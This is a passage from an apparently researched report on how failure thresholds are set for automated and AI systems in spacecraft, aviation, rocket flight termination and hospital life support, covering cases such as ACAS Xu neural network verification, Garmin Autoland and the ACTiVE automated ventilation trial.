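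False alarms can be as difficult as missed faults. On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the station indicated toxic ammonia in the air, and the crew retreated to the Russian segment. Controllers saw no other signs of a leak and traced the alarm to a faulty electronic unit. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) adapts the event to a Mars voyage. In its proposal, pre-approved software closes off the ventilation, an AI collects evidence from the crew and the sensors, and the crew authorises the response. The proposal's diagnostic accuracy has not yet been measured. Closing off the ventilation first is sensible because it allows more time to find out whether the alarm is real.

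#### Advising on a repair

When an AI advises the crew, the time to effect determines how many wrong answers they have time to try. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) tested language models on a simulated underwater vehicle whose centre of gravity had shifted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked the true cause first in 43 to 75 per cent of trials, depending on the prompt, and among its top three in 85 to 90 per cent. If a spacecraft adviser performed the same way, a crew with time to test only one suggestion would test a wrong one in 25 to 57 per cent of cases, and a crew with time for three would miss the cause in 10 to 15 per cent. Both rates are far above 1 in 500, though astronauts would also use their own judgement, and not every wrong diagnosis is fatal.

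A Mars ship would also have to run its adviser on board. In the test, the best of the smaller models that ran locally had the true cause among its top three in 60 to 78 per cent of trials, so results from the largest models on Earth may overstate how well a model the crew could take along would perform.

Advice also has to be exact. *Context Aware AI Assistant and AR Interface for Lunar Extravehicular Activity (EVA)* (2026) scored a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, out of ten on 111 simulated spacewalk scenarios.

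| Scenario | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 10.0 |
| One fault | 8.15 |
| Several faults | 7.73 |
| Readings close to a safety limit | 5.24 |
| Faults in the lunar vehicle | 3.96 |

Near a limit, the model sometimes rounded a tank pressure or put the readings in the wrong order. The vehicle faults included a restart with 13 steps that had to be done in order. Stronger models now exist and would probably score better. A few lines of conventional code can also compare a pressure with a limit perfectly, so an adviser doesn't need to do it from memory.

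Tests of Daphne suggest a more modest benefit, as it helped more in the laboratory than with experienced crews. In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne AT* (Josan, 2022), each participant treated five simulated faults with the assistant and five without. Texas A&M University reports that people solved more faults with Daphne, in less time and with less mental effort, but that their awareness of the situation did not change significantly. Eight crews of four then used it in NASA's habitat, and San Saba News reports no significant effect on their timing. With only eight crews, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

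#### Direct control

On 27 May 2025, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues used a learned controller to steer a free-flying robot inside the space station, the first such flight they knew of (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, 2025). They had trained the controller by trial and error in a simulator, varying the robot's mass and destination so that it would cope with different conditions in orbit. The flight shows that training in simulation can carry over to weightlessness, but it does not provide a failure rate for life support, where a mistake may do much more damage than a small robot's collision with a wall.

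The best life support settings to put under AI control first are those that act slowly. If a learned controller chose the scrubber's fan speed, a conventional monitor with its own carbon dioxide sensor could switch the fan to a fixed speed when the level rose too high. The error would be much easier to recognise than one in a camera-guided landing, and the crew would have hours to respond. *Space AI* (2025) recommends that life support AI show its uncertainty, keep working in a reduced form after a fault and leave high-consequence actions under clear human authority.

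Valves that open to space are a poor candidate for AI control. The air might last only four minutes, so a simple pressure switch would have to be able to close the valve without waiting for the AI or the crew.

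## Aircraft and rocket systems that act in an emergency

A pressure switch that seals a leaking cabin sits idle for most of a mission, and engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand. That figure counts missed actions, such as the switch staying open during a real leak. It doesn't count wrongful actions, such as the switch closing on a false reading and trapping an astronaut in the wrong module. Systems that avoid collisions, land an aircraft or destroy a stray rocket can fail in the same two ways, so they need a separate threshold for each.

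### How rare emergencies make wrongful actions dominate

Suppose a system takes control of an aircraft when it detects a certain emergency. The emergency happens once in a million flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the system acts. The system checks for it once a second, so it makes 3.6 billion checks for every real emergency, and in nearly all of them it could take control by mistake. One such mistake in 20 causes a crash.

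crashes = (emergencies × chance of a miss) + (wrongful actions × chance that one causes a crash)

| Design | Crashes from missed actions | Crashes from wrongful actions | Total per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Misses 1 emergency in 10; 1 false trigger in 100 million checks | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Misses 1 in 1,000; 1 false trigger in 100 million checks | 0.001 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
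| Misses 1 in 10; 1 false trigger in 10 billion checks | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.12 |

One false trigger in every 100 million checks means 36 wrongful takeovers per million hours, enough that the aircraft would be safer without the system. Detecting emergencies a hundred times more reliably barely changes the total risk, whereas cutting false triggers by the same factor makes the system worth having, even though it still misses one emergency in ten.

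An emergency system can fail by missing an emergency or by acting when it shouldn't, as MCAS did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Designers usually can't reduce both kinds of failure by adjusting the trigger, because a more sensitive trigger catches more emergencies but also reacts to more harmless events. To reduce both, they need better information, such as a second sensor that has to agree with the first.

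### Collision avoidance and the risk ratio

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is less than about a minute away. Air traffic control and flight planning normally keep aircraft apart long before TCAS is needed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours.

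Real collisions are too rare to measure how much such a system helps, so engineers simulate encounters with and without it. They count near collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. The result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.1 means it removes 90 per cent of the risk. According to Katz and colleagues, simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 (a ratio of 0.125) if one aircraft has it and about 62 (a ratio of 0.016) if both have it and their pilots obey it.

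#### The limit for drones

A drone has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sensors on Amazon's delivery drones reliably detect an aircraft without a radio beacon only when it is less than a kilometre away, which leaves seconds to react. The drone may also have only a few tens of metres to manoeuvre before it meets other hazards.

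The standards body ASTM limits the risk ratio for smaller drones in its detect and avoid standard. The 2020 edition required a ratio of 0.30 or lower against crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, according to *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023). ASTM has since published a new edition and is planning another. Its *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* lists "Refining the Risk Ratios" as the first task.

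A limit of 0.30 should be compared with the performance of two pilots who rely on their eyes, although it looks lenient beside TCAS. Near collisions with a small drone are also less likely to become real ones, because the drone is a small target. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* multiplies the ratio by the chance that a near collision becomes a collision.

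| Encounter | Risk ratio × chance that a near collision becomes a collision |
|---|---|
| Drone at the 0.30 limit and a crewed aircraft | 0.00018 to 0.0003 |
| Two crewed aircraft whose pilots look out for each other | 0.0001 to 0.006 |

The paper concludes that drones at the limit would be at least as safe as crewed aircraft are with each other. That holds over most of the range for pilots, but two pilots at the best end would do better than the drone.

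This human baseline depends on which pilots the researchers measure. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), an FAA-funded university study, used performance data from 137 pilots and tracked their eye movements in flight. Less experienced pilots often searched only a narrow part of the view. The researchers recommend that drone limits require at least the level of safety of two such pilots meeting without electronic help.

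A ratio also does not limit the number of collisions, which depends on how often aircraft meet. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) therefore applies only where encounters happen no more than once in four days on average. If a drone had encounters at that rate, and 1 in 100 would become a near collision without avoidance, it would have about 0.27 near collisions a year at the 0.30 limit. At the upper estimate of the collision chances above, 10,000 such drones would hit two or three crewed aircraft a year. The public would be unlikely to accept that total, even though each drone complied with the ratio.

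#### What the ratio hides

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without avoidance. One system prevents 82 of them and causes none. Another prevents 90 but causes 8 new ones. Both systems leave 18 near collisions where there were 100, so both have a ratio of 0.18. The ratio does not show that the second system endangers people who would otherwise have been safe.

The ratio also excludes harmless false alarms. *Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio* leaves them out of its analysis but warns designers to balance sensitivity against them. Pilots who receive many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting the necessary ones. TCAS began to produce too many unnecessary alerts as air traffic increased, and its interconnected, hand-written rules were hard to change safely.

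Its successor, ACAS X, was designed from the start to account for false alarms. Its designers assign a large penalty to a collision and a smaller one to each alert, and a computer works backwards from every possible collision to find the action with the lowest expected penalty. The results go into a large table that the aircraft consults in flight. If another aircraft is at nearly the same height but still some distance away, the best action may be to wait, because it is not yet clear whether to climb or descend.

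### ACAS Xu: what checking a neural network proved

ACAS Xu is the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, and it can also advise turns. Its lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for typical certified flight computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five options: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or do nothing.

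Formal checking can cover every input in a stated range, whereas a simulation tries only some of them. These networks suit formal checking because each of their 300 neurons passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once a checker fixes which neurons are "on", meaning that they pass their number on, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. There are 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, far too many to try one by one. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary, which rules out huge groups of patterns at once.

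| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, "do nothing" keeps a good score | Held in 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "do nothing" is never the worst option | Held in 1 network; failed in 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "do nothing" (two properties) | Both held in all 42 networks tested |
| Six properties of single networks | Four held, one failed, one had no answer in time |

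The researchers later judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks had a bias towards repeating their previous advice. The single failure was a real disagreement with the table, and they planned to correct it by retraining. The proofs were also slow, and the first property took about four and a half days of computing.

Checking has become much faster since then. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), one program settled all 186 checks in the set, proving 139 and finding violations in the other 47. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu check.

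#### Correct answers and safe flights

Those properties concern one answer at a time, but a collision depends on a sequence of answers and on how the aircraft moves between them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked the networks and the aircraft's motion together, working backwards from every possible near collision to see whether the networks could have led the aircraft there. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, all of which made the system's task easier.

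Their method usually found near collisions in less than a minute. In one case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving out of its way, but the networks turned the drone back into the other aircraft's path. A good risk ratio can hide this kind of wrongful action. Random testing would probably have missed some of the failures. When the two aircraft were also changing height relative to each other, 1.5 million random simulations found an average of only 0.07 near collisions.

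Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a modified version that rounded its inputs to a grid, and only for limited speeds. One proof covered drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound. Another covered a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. Neither proof is enough for a delivery drone, which may meet aircraft at many different speeds. An earlier paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), verified the whole control loop, but only for two simplified systems inspired by ACAS X.

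A newer approach is to store corrections for the network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks on every point of a grid of inputs and put the correction for each wrong answer into a small table, which the aircraft checks before using the network. On two simplified systems, the networks were right for 99.65 and 97.77 per cent of the points, and the tables covered the rest. The networks and tables together took up about 5 and 223 megabytes respectively.

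This guarantees agreement with the original table at every grid point, which testing a sample cannot do. It does not show that the original table prevents collisions, so engineers still have to validate that. The grid for a full ACAS Xu would be about 10,000 times larger. For small, regular problems, a learned component may be unnecessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes a compact form of the table that engineers can check exactly. The approach has no obvious equivalent for a camera-based system, because nobody can list every possible photograph with its correct answer.

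### Automatic landing when the pilot cannot fly

Garmin's Autoland is for small aircraft whose only pilot has become incapacitated. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can activate itself when it detects signs that the pilot is no longer in control. It chooses an airport based on distance, fuel, weather and runway length, sends air traffic control updates on its actions, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who is able to fly can switch it off.

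Autoland follows rules that engineers wrote and has no learned component, so its success is not evidence that learned systems can do the same job.

The FAA first approved it in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. The FAA approves it separately for each aircraft type, using the same approach of severity classes and software assurance levels as for airliners. The failure limits can be looser, because FAA guidance for small aircraft limits catastrophic failure conditions to between one per million and one per billion flight hours, depending on the aircraft's size and engines.

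Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland in February 2025. The cabin lost pressure, the system engaged, and the aircraft landed safely. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither of the two pilots on board was incapacitated. They had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

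It is hard to say whether this action was correct. The loss of pressure was real, and pilots without oxygen can pass out quickly, but these pilots could have flown the aircraft themselves. One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

#### Does a fatal alternative justify a higher failure rate?

If the pilot is unconscious and nobody else can fly, an automatic landing system that fails one time in ten still saves nine aircraft in ten. Holding it to the failure threshold for airliners would protect nobody in a real emergency, but the system also has to detect whether there is an emergency.

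Let g be the share of activations in which the pilot really is incapacitated, and f the chance that an automatic landing ends in a crash. Assume that able pilots always land safely and incapacitated ones never do. Without the system, the chance of a crash on these flights is g. If the system always keeps control, the chance is f. The system therefore saves lives only if

f < g

If half of all activations are genuine, a system that crashes on one landing in ten greatly reduces the number of crashes. But if only 1 activation in 1,000 is genuine, the same system causes 100 crashes for every one that would have happened without it. It would have to land safely at least 99.9 per cent of the time to avoid increasing the number of crashes. The permitted failure rate in a real emergency therefore depends on how well the designers have prevented false activations.

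An off switch lets able pilots cancel wrongful activations. If they cancel 99 per cent of them, and 1 activation in 1,000 is genuine, the system's break-even failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 9 per cent. That benefit disappears if the pilots are confused or the switch fails, so designers have to test cancellation as carefully as landing.

Breaking even is also a poor target, because a wrongful activation kills people who were in no danger, whereas the people who die in a failed rescue would probably have died anyway. A regulator can reasonably accept a fairly high chance that a rescue fails while holding wrongful activation that cannot be cancelled to the same limit as any other catastrophic failure.

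### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or concentrate on a target and fail to notice the ground. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system is conventional software, like Autoland, and compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When almost no time remains to avoid a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

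The system's designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collisions. Preventing a crash comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. A wrongful pull-up could injure the pilot or throw the aircraft into a nearby one, so the system should not intervene if its data may be unreliable. It also waits until the last moment to act, because pilots dive and fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. As a result, some crashes will happen that a system quicker to intervene would have prevented.

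No designer can follow this order of priorities literally, since only a system that never acts is certain to do no harm. Following it in practice means setting a strict limit on wrongful actions, then a limit on interruptions, and preventing as many crashes as possible within both limits. ACAS X instead adds penalties for collisions and alerts into one total, so a large enough reduction in collisions can justify more alerts.

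By the early 2020s, the system had saved at least ten F-16s. In a 2016 case over Arizona, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft dived at more than 600 knots until the system pulled it up. The evidence for these saves is strong because each aircraft's recorded path shows where it was heading. The count does not include how often the system pulled up wrongly, so it can't establish the net benefit by itself.

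### Rocket flight termination

A rocket that strays from its course can threaten the public. Many rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, which shuts down the engines or breaks the rocket up before it reaches a populated area. A safety officer on the ground used to give the command, but on many rockets an onboard computer now does so when the rocket crosses limits that engineers set before launch.

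US limits are in Part 450 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA adopted in 2020. The expected number of public casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries, may not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or 1 per 10,000 launches. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. The second limit prevents a launch from meeting the first while concentrating all the risk on one household.

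Both limits apply to each launch, so the yearly risk grows with the number of launches. A person exposed to the full individual limit in 100 launches a year would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of death or serious injury that year. HSE's upper limit for the public is also 1 in 10,000 a year, but it covers only the risk of death.

Where an uncontrolled failure could cause more than 0.01 casualties on average, the termination system must have a reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. An invented launch shows why the figure has to be so high. The rocket has a 1 in 20 chance of heading for a town, where its crash would cause two casualties on average:

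without termination: 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 expected casualties

with termination: 0.05 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.0001 expected casualties

The launch goes from 1,000 times the limit to exactly the limit, with nothing left over for falling debris.

By the rule of three, testing the complete system to that standard would take about 3,000 successful firings. Engineers instead duplicate the system and test its parts. Two independent channels that each work 97 per cent of the time fail together in 0.09 per cent of cases, and about 100 successful tests of each channel would support the 97 per cent figure. As with the aircraft sensors, a shared battery or a common design error would invalidate the calculation.

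Both kinds of failure have happened. In April 2023, SpaceX's first full Starship rocket went out of control over the Gulf of Mexico. Its termination charges fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, far longer than intended. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, which was flying normally, because a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment had lost the rocket's data.

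Limits on public risk do little to prevent the mistaken destruction of a healthy rocket like Electron, because destroying one over the sea seldom endangers anyone and the owner bears the loss. If astronauts are on board, a wrongful termination could kill them. A 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongful termination would by itself reach the limit that NASA's 2010 requirements set on the risk of losing a commercial crew during ascent, unless an escape system carried the capsule clear first. Delaying the destruct charges gives the capsule time to get away, but a stray rocket could get closer to a town during the delay.

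## Hospital life support: ventilators and other automatic treatment

A ventilator moves air into and out of the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Like an automatic landing system, it may be all that keeps a person alive, so a ventilator that sometimes fails can still save many lives. Aviation regulators publish a single probability limit for all catastrophic failure conditions, whereas medical regulators expect each manufacturer to set its own limits and show that its device does more good than harm.

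### Manufacturers set their own limits

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Its third edition, *Medical devices* (2019), requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

A single risk threshold for all devices would be hard to choose because their benefits differ so much. A ventilator that fatally injured 1 patient in 1,000 would be well worth using if most of the patients on it would die without it. An insulin pump with the same risk would be a bad choice for people who can safely inject themselves.

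*Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* describes how manufacturers decide what risk is acceptable. Van Vroonhoven, who wrote it, works for the manufacturer Philips and led the group responsible for the standard. Top management sets a policy based on regulations, technical standards and what similar devices achieve. The company writes its criteria into a plan before it judges the finished design, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria to fit the result.

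The company may count probability per use, per procedure, per device, per hour or across a population. It can also split the probability of harm into two factors:

P(harm) = P(dangerous situation) × P(harm, given that situation)

Suppose a faulty sensor causes a ventilator to give a patient too little oxygen once in 10,000 patient-days, and 1 such case in 50 causes serious harm. The risk of serious harm is then 1 in 500,000 patient-days. If patients spend five days on the ventilator on average, the risk is 1 in 100,000 per patient. If 10,000 of these ventilators are each in use for 200 days a year, four patients a year are seriously harmed. All three figures describe the same risk, though managers may find the last one harder to accept.

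If the company can't practicably reduce a risk enough to meet the criteria, it may argue that the benefits outweigh the risk. If that argument fails, it has to change the design, exclude vulnerable patients or abandon the device. It must also weigh all the remaining risks together against the benefits, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Airliner manufacturers normally avoid having to add up the risks by assuming that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

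The weakness of this system is that the company that sells the device also chooses the criteria and estimates the risk. Regulators can challenge both, but two ventilators may still meet different limits, and a patient cannot tell which limit is stricter.

### Software that is assumed to fail

A second standard, IEC 62304, governs how manufacturers develop medical software. *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment by the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines three safety classes based on the harm that could remain after accounting for protections outside the software.

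| Class | Harm the software could contribute to | One requirement that applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or only an acceptable risk | Test the software as a whole |
| B | An unacceptable risk of an injury that is not serious | Also verify each separate unit |
| C | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | Also write a detailed design for each unit |

The 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100 per cent probability of failure for software that could cause a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had agreed on how to calculate that probability with traditional statistics. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, some companies and auditors applied this assumption to every risk estimate, which made almost any standalone program look unacceptable. The 2015 text applies the assumption only when manufacturers choose the software's safety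 class.

The medical assumption treats software failure as certain, whereas aviation regulators, who also have no usable failure rate for software, leave it out of the numerical calculation. Assuming failure forces designers to ask what would protect the patient if the program went wrong. A mechanical relief valve, for example, can stop a faulty program from overinflating the lungs but not from delivering too little air, so the software could still be in class C.

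The assumption suits learned components, because a designer can apply it without knowing how often a neural network makes mistakes. But someone must still anticipate each dangerous output.

For other risk estimates, the Johner Institute suggests that well-developed and thoroughly tested software should fail in no more than 1 use in 100. Using this figure instead of assuming certain failure makes the estimated risk a hundred times lower, but the institute offers little evidence for it. By the rule of three, a manufacturer could support the figure with 300 realistic uses without a failure, so manufacturers have little excuse for simply assuming it.

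A second edition of IEC 62304 is in preparation. A 2025 draft drew almost 1,500 comments, and the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that publication might not come until 2029.

### How an automatic ventilator works

With a conventional ventilator, doctors or nurses set the size and rate of the breaths and the amount of oxygen, then change them as the patient's condition changes. An automatic ventilator uses closed-loop control, which means it measures the patient's response and makes many of these changes itself.

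One such system is INTELLiVENT-ASV, from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's review of a trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV, describes how the system chooses its settings. The table shows the steps in this kind of automatic ventilator.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A clip estimates the oxygen in the blood, and another sensor measures carbon dioxide in the exhaled air | Carbon monoxide poisoning can make the oxygen reading unreliable |
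| Target | Staff select the patient's condition, which sets target ranges, such as 92 to 96 per cent oxygen saturation | Staff select the wrong condition |
| Adjustment | Software changes the breaths, the oxygen and the pressure that keeps the lungs open | It reacts too strongly or too late |
| Limits | Software keeps each setting within a permitted range | The range is too wide for this patient |
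| Alarm | The ventilator alerts staff to a danger it can't correct | Nobody comes in time |
| Fallback | The ventilator changes to fixed settings, or a clinician takes over | The fixed settings no longer suit the patient |

If a patient's carbon dioxide is too high, the ventilator has to move more air. The level is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of fresh air that reaches the depths of the lungs each minute. Suppose a patient has a carbon dioxide level of 50 millimetres of mercury with 4 litres of fresh air a minute, and the target is 40:

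air needed = 4 × 50 / 40 = 5 litres a minute

The software can supply the air a patient needs each minute with fewer large breaths or more small ones. If 150 millilitres of each breath fills only the airways, a patient who needs about 14 breaths a minute at 500 millilitres would need about 33 at 300 millilitres. INTELLiVENT uses published formulas to find the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least work and puts the least mechanical power into the lungs.

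Delayed readings make it harder for software to control a patient's oxygen. Suppose the oxygen reading lags 30 seconds behind the patient, and the software raises the oxygen by 5 percentage points every 10 seconds while the reading is low. By the time the first increase shows up in the reading, the software will have made about two more. It may then lower the oxygen too far and keep alternating between too much and too little. Designers can prevent this by having the software make smaller changes or wait longer between them.

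The fallback works only if the ventilator detects a fault. A disconnected sensor is easy to detect, but one that reads 94 per cent when the patient's oxygen saturation is 86 per cent appears normal. The software will then keep the patient at a dangerously low oxygen level without sounding an alarm.

### What the FDA and IEC 60601-1-10 ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* in 2023. The guidance is not binding and sets no maximum failure probability. It recommends that manufacturers study how responses to treatment differ between patients and how one patient's response changes over time. Manufacturers should then test the device under the worst conditions they can foresee, such as a noisy sensor or a new drug that changes the patient's response.

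The FDA also suggests limits on the total treatment delivered, how fast it changes and how far it may overshoot. One such limit would prevent a device that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas from supplying less than 21 per cent oxygen, about the level in ordinary air. If a sensor is disconnected, a drug-delivery device could continue at a preset rate and alert the staff. It should show them why it changed mode and how much of the drug the patient has already received.

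The international standard for closed-loop devices is IEC 60601-1-10, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). Its introduction warns that classical software validation may not be enough to keep the risks acceptable under all clinical conditions. According to the Johner Institute, the standard requires manufacturers to specify how the device behaves normally and in the worst case, analyse disturbances, restrict the device's output where necessary and keep a log. The European Union places closed-loop treatment devices in its highest risk class.

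EASA's current guidance bans learned controllers from the most dangerous tasks in aircraft, but neither of these documents has a similar ban. IECEE's *IEC 60601-1-10:2007* (2007) lists neural networks among the controllers it covers. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it and how they divided the data between training and testing. It also asks them to explain how well the patients in those data represent the people who will use the device. It recommends that they discuss the design and test plan with the agency before applying for approval.

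### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, the largest direct test of automatic ventilation against clinicians. Between October 2020 and June 2025, researchers at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomly assigned adults who had been ventilated for no more than an hour to INTELLiVENT, an automatic system, or to a conventional ventilator. They analysed 602 patients in the automatic group and 599 in the conventional group.

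The main measure was how many of the first 28 days a patient spent alive and off the ventilator, with deaths counted as zero days. The table also includes other results from the Bottom Line.

| Result | Automatic | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Median days alive and off the ventilator | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Median days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
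| Severe lack of oxygen in the blood | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mainly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The main measure, deaths or time on the ventilator, did not differ significantly between the groups. The automatic group had fewer episodes of severe oxygen shortage and less rescue treatment, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes compared. Automatic ventilation also avoided dangerous settings more often, though only 13 per cent of patients had enough data for that comparison.

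The Bottom Line's conclusion that the trial establishes the safety of automatic ventilation is too strong if safety means no more deaths than with conventional care. The death rate was 0.7 percentage points higher with automatic ventilation, with a 95 per cent margin of about 5.5 points either way. The result is compatible with anything from about five fewer deaths per 100 patients to about six more. If the true death rates were equal, a trial would need about 73,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out one extra death per 100.

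Such a comparison can't measure rare device failures. A software fault that killed 1 patient in 10,000 would probably not have occurred in the trial, and even if it had, it would have been hard to recognise among more than 400 deaths. Manufacturers have to look for these faults through hazard analysis, stress tests and reports from hospitals.

The human baseline was also demanding, because clinicians in the conventional group followed strict rules for protecting the lungs and reducing support. Automation might compare better with care in hospitals that have fewer specialists. However, the trial excluded patients with severe obesity, certain nerve and muscle diseases or unreliable oxygen readings, so the results may not apply to them. The researchers also had to exclude about a fifth of the randomised patients for lack of written consent.

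Staff could override INTELLiVENT's presets at any time, so the trial provides little evidence about how safe the system would be without trained people supervising it.

### Insulin dosing and glucose sensors

The numerical performance limits for automated insulin delivery apply to the sensor, which sits under the skin and estimates glucose. A controller then calculates the dose and a pump delivers the insulin. Too much insulin can lower glucose until the person has a seizure or loses consciousness.

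The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets accuracy limits for sensors that can send readings to other devices, including insulin systems. Manufacturers must compare the readings with laboratory measurements of blood glucose. The figures below are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

| Sensor reading | Close to the blood value | Not badly wrong |
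|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

Across the whole range, more than 87 per cent of readings must also be within 20 per cent of the blood value. The study has to show each of these percentages with 95 per cent confidence, so a sensor that only just reaches one of them in a small study will fail.

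The FDA sets stricter limits on errors that could lead to the opposite of the correct treatment. When the sensor reads below 70, no matching blood value may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. At most 1 per cent of readings may show glucose clearly rising when it is falling fast, and the same limit applies to the opposite error.

Even if a rule allows no errors in a study, the number of readings limits how low an error rate the study can demonstrate. If a study compared 10,000 independent readings with blood samples and found no reversal, the rule of three would still allow a true rate of up to 3 in 10,000. For a sensor that reports every five minutes, or 288 times a day, that would mean one reversal about every 12 days.

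The effect of a sensor error depends on how the controller responds. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. Their true level is at the target of 100, but the sensor reads 150. A controller that immediately corrected the whole difference would give one unit too many and bring them down to 50, which is dangerously low. A controller that gave a little insulin at a time and waited for further readings would do much less damage, unless the sensor stayed wrong for hours.

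The sensor limits therefore can't be converted directly into a yearly risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The FDA's database also has a separate category for sensors under this rule that are not intended for use with automated insulin dosing. A manufacturer of a complete system still has to show that its sensor, controller and pump work safely together.

### Learned components and planned updates

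Most established closed-loop treatment uses rules and equations that engineers wrote. INTELLiVENT, for example, uses formulas to calculate breaths. The main insulin controllers of the late 2010s and early 2020s, such as Medtronic's 670G and Tandem's Control-IQ, also used conventional control methods and adapted some settings to the user. Adapting a few settings in an equation is much easier to limit and test than retraining a neural network.

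The FDA's public list of AI devices passed 1,000 entries in the mid-2020s. Most of these devices analyse medical images, and a doctor usually considers the result before treating the patient, so they are poor evidence for giving learned software direct control of a ventilator.

Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some future changes along with the original device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make, its tests for them and the risks they could create. If a change stays within the approved plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer does not need a new application for it. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

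This lets a manufacturer quickly correct a network that performs badly for some patients. But a retrained network needs new evidence that it works, so the plan is adequate only if it requires good tests after each update.

### Does a clinician at the bedside justify a looser threshold?

Manufacturers can argue that a device should be allowed to fail more often if a nurse or doctor is there to correct it. IEC 62304 also counts health care procedures among the outside protections that can lower a software's safety class. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction when it classified the MCAS hazard.

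The argument depends on how often clinicians prevent the harm:

permitted failure rate = limit on harm / chance that staff fail to prevent it

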